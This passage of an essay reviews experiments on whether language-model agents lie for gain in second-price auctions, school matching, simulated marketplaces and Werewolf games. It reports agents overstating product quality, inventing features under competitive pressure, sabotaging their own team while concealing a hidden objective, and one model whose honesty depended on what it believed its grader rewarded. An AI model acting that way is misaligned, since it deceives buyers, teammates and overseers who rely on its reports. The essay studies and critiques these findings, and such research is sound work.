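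When the prompt included a short explanation that the bid decides whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, the average error fell to $1.95. Spelling out what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to $1.29. In a separate test of deferred acceptance with four students and four schools, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. This fell to 0.2% after they read that a rejection only redirects an application to the next school.

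These explanations did not change the payoffs, so a model that was underbidding for gain would have had no reason to stop. The original errors probably came from a lack of understanding. The auction results are slightly less secure than they look, because they narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance once corrected for all twenty prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried.

Changing the auction format had a similar effect. In an ascending auction, the price rises and each bidder only has to decide whether to stay in. The best strategy is the same as in the sealed second-price auction, but Gemma's average underbid shrank from $5.30 to $0.30 and GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50. People also bid closer to their values in ascending auctions.

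The strongest sign of habit comes from GPT-4o's behaviour under different payment rules:

| What the winner pays | Equilibrium bid, as a share of value | GPT-4o's bid, as a share of value | Plans that state an intention to underbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own bid | 0.67 | 0.82 | 66% |
| The second-highest bid | 1 | 0.88 | 68% |
| The third-highest bid | 2 | 0.88 | 60% |

GPT-4o bid below its value in first-price auctions, where understating can help, but it did much the same when understating could not help and when theory recommended bidding far above its value. The first-price bids alone therefore do not show that it understates strategically. Many of the models' written plans included keeping a profit margin, which makes sense only for a bidder that pays its own bid.

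Mistakes of this size also cost the bidder little. Suppose a bidder values the item at $35 and its two rivals bid their true values, each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $49. Bidding $32 instead of $35 changes the result only if the higher rival bid falls between those amounts. This lowers the bidder's expected profit of nearly $6 by about 12 cents. Training a model on its auction profits would therefore correct such errors only slowly.

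Newer models mostly no longer make these bidding errors. Under the standard description, the bids of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their values by an average of 3 cents. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the rule so that the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 went from exact bids to an average error of $8.70. In many of its plans, it mistook the auction for a first-price one and correctly derived the best bid for that. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. An auctioneer who saw only Claude's low bids could easily have suspected it of underbidding strategically.

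In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), Albayaydh and Zhao ran a small experiment with a second-price auction in which three bidders had values of 40, 65 and 90. They repeated it 30 times with each of two models, and the bidder with the value of 90 won every time. With llama-4-scout, that bidder bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. With the smaller llama-3.1-8b, it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

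Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that whether a rule's guarantee of honesty carries over to language models depends on the model. That is true of the bids, but if the other two agents bid their values, any winning bid between 75 and 100 leads to the same price, 65, and the same profit, 25. The smaller model neither gained nor lost by bidding inexactly, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would lie for a profit. An early version of the test also made llama-4-scout look less truthful than it was, because the program took the first number in each answer as the bid when the model had put its bid last.

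### Sellers who know more than buyers

Sellers have a more obvious reason to lie. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) simulated an online marketplace where GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. Each seller chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then leave a rating.

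The prices made lying more profitable on each sale. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item, $1 on a low-quality item sold as such, and $6 on a low-quality item sold as high-quality. In some markets, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with a *warrant*, a deposit of $8. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and a seller caught lying lost the deposit, for a net loss of $2. With a warrant, lying earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, where *p* is the chance of a challenge, so honest high-quality sales are more profitable once *p* exceeds one quarter.

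Without warrants, an average of 45.8 sales per run were counterfeit, meaning the seller had overstated the quality. With warrants, the average fell to 14.0. Total sales rose from 357 to about 462, so the counterfeit share fell from roughly 13% to 3%. This drop is consistent with sellers responding to incentives, but the evidence is thin because each market was run only five times and counterfeit sales without warrants varied widely between runs.

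The 13% is also surprisingly low for a market in which each lie earned an extra $2. Sellers may have had an incentive to protect their ratings. GPT-4o may also have been trained to be reluctant to lie, or may not have noticed the opportunity. Lei and colleagues asked sellers about their intentions before they acted, and every seller indicated that it would exploit the end of the game, when ratings no longer matter. But sellers produced the most low-quality goods in the first round, about 48 items, and between 10 and 13 in each later round. Their stated intentions were therefore a poor guide to their behavior, and they may have got the plan from the questions.

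Lei and colleagues then let sellers exchange messages and added news of higher fees, a price war or mounting debts. Without warrants, sellers made between 7 and 10 counterfeit sales per run, far fewer than in markets with neither messages nor bad news. The messages and the bad news were introduced together, so their effects cannot be separated. Warrants brought counterfeit sales close to zero except in the price war, where they made little difference (8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without).

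Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied a marketplace whose operator never learns whether a claim is true, which makes the designer's problem harder. Each of four models (Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash) wrote listings from real product catalogues in competition with rival merchants. Even with an instruction to be honest, between 63% and 80% of the claims that merchants added under competitive pressure had no support in the product's record.

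These claims would have won sales. When language models acted as buyers and chose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, even the most sceptical model chose the false listing 80% of the time. Merchants invented little when their products were distinctive and much more when rivals sold nearly the same thing, as one would expect if competition drove the behaviour.

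It is less certain whether these claims count as misreports. Yang and colleagues showed each merchant only some of the product's true features, so a merchant that wrote "waterproof" might have guessed wrongly about a feature it could not check. That is careless, but it differs from contradicting information it had been given. The prompts that applied pressure also told merchants to win the sale or match their rivals, which conflicted with the instruction to be honest.

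### A penalty that agents ignored

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty based only on customer complaints. A merchant with reputation *r*, between 0 and 1, and complaint rate *D* loses

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

from its reputation, and a lower reputation means fewer sales. The threshold τ is slightly above the rate at which satisfied customers complain by mistake, so honest merchants lose nothing. The constant *c* sets the overall severity. The factor with λ makes the penalty heavier for trusted merchants, whose customers are less likely to notice a false claim. With λ at about 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with no reputation.

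The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote, and they kept inventing features while their sales fell. They cut back only when Yang and colleagues added a note, after any round in which a merchant's score had dropped, to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have reduced them. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of invented claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A general note of the same length, shown at the same times, had almost no effect.

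Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since merchants lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying reduced their sales. But they also report that merchants became honest when the note appeared in every round, even if they faced no penalty, so the note can produce honesty by itself. To isolate self-interest, they would have needed merchants that received the same note at the same moments but kept their reputation.

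The experiment is better evidence for Kolt's point about competence. A person who lost half of their customers would probably ask why, but these models mostly didn't connect the loss to their own claims until something prompted them to. Even when a prompt explained in every round how invented claims reduce reputation and sales, about half of the claims that merchants added were still invented, though the merchants often wrote about correcting themselves.

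The merchants were no better at exploiting the rule. When Yang and colleagues told some of them to invent only as much as the threshold allowed, they went far over it. Between 47% and 77% of the claims they added were invented, and their reputations collapsed. Relying on this clumsiness would still be risky for a designer, because retraining the merchants on their sales could adapt their behavior to both the penalty and the tolerated margin without any merchant understanding either.

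### Hidden objectives in a game of Werewolf

In the experiments so far, everyone could see the agents' conflict of interest. In *Even More Deception* (July 2026), Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues hid the conflict from the other players. They used Werewolf, a party game in which six villagers try to identify two werewolves among them through discussion and votes. One villager, the Seer, can secretly learn a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect a player from attack.

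In each game, the prompt could change one player's objective without changing its role, telling it either to care only about its own survival or to help the other side win. Fauchard and colleagues ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective. The models were Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini.

The agents acted on their new objectives. Depending on the model, a Doctor that cared only about survival protected itself 24% to 70% of the time, compared with 6% to 15% normally. A selfish Seer shared its role or its findings in 37% of its statements, down from 53%. Villagers told to sabotage their own side significantly reduced its chance of winning, in one case by 57 percentage points.

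Selfishness was less successful than sabotage. A selfish villager reduced its team's chance of winning by about 14 percentage points on average, though the drop was statistically significant in only a few cases, and its own chance of survival did not improve significantly. Staying quiet can attract suspicion in this game, so withholding information may have been a bad strategy. An observer who saw only the results would conclude that these agents had no selfish objective.

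The other players mostly failed to identify the player with a different goal, even when Fauchard and colleagues periodically asked them whether there might be one. The agents' private reasoning differed clearly between objectives, but their public statements scored as very similar in meaning on an automatic measure. That measure does not check whether a statement is true, and Fauchard and colleagues did not analyse the discussions' content in detail, so the experiment shows concealment more clearly than lying.

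### Objectives from prompts and from training

All of these agents got their objectives from a prompt, which specified which school they preferred, what an item was worth to them, or that they should win the sale. The experiments can show that a model will send false reports to pursue an objective it has been given, but not that it has objectives of its own or would misreport to protect them.

Prompts can also lead models to act out a character instead of maximising their payoff. Zhu and colleagues told some bidders to be averse to risk. Bidding one's value is still the best strategy for such a bidder in a second-price auction, but the average error rose from $3.20 to $4.71. In the school-choice test, the same instruction raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 4% to 19%.

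For designers such as auctioneers and marketplace operators, it hardly matters whether an agent's objective is its own or its owner's. They deal with agents that other people have instructed to get a good deal, and a lie told to get a low price causes the same loss either way. The matching results suggest that such agents can already find profitable lies under well-known rules, so these designers have good reason to choose rules that reward honesty and to explain them plainly.

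A developer who worries about its own model needs different evidence, showing whether training has given the model a lasting preference, such as for high scores or for being deployed, that changes its reports when no prompt asks for it. The comparison of early and late versions of a model described earlier comes closer, because the late version's honesty depended more on what it believed its grader rewarded. But the model was also given those beliefs in the experiment, which covered only one training run.

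These experiments also don't give a rate at which deployed agents misreport. The stakes were imaginary, most of the rules were textbook cases, and many of the models were old. The older models probably make the results look more reassuring than they should. GPT-4o underbid out of habit, while the newest models in the auction tests usually found the best bid. Greater skill makes reports more accurate when honesty is the best strategy, but it also helps models find lies that would benefit them, as under the Boston rule, so any honesty that came from not seeing the opportunity will disappear.
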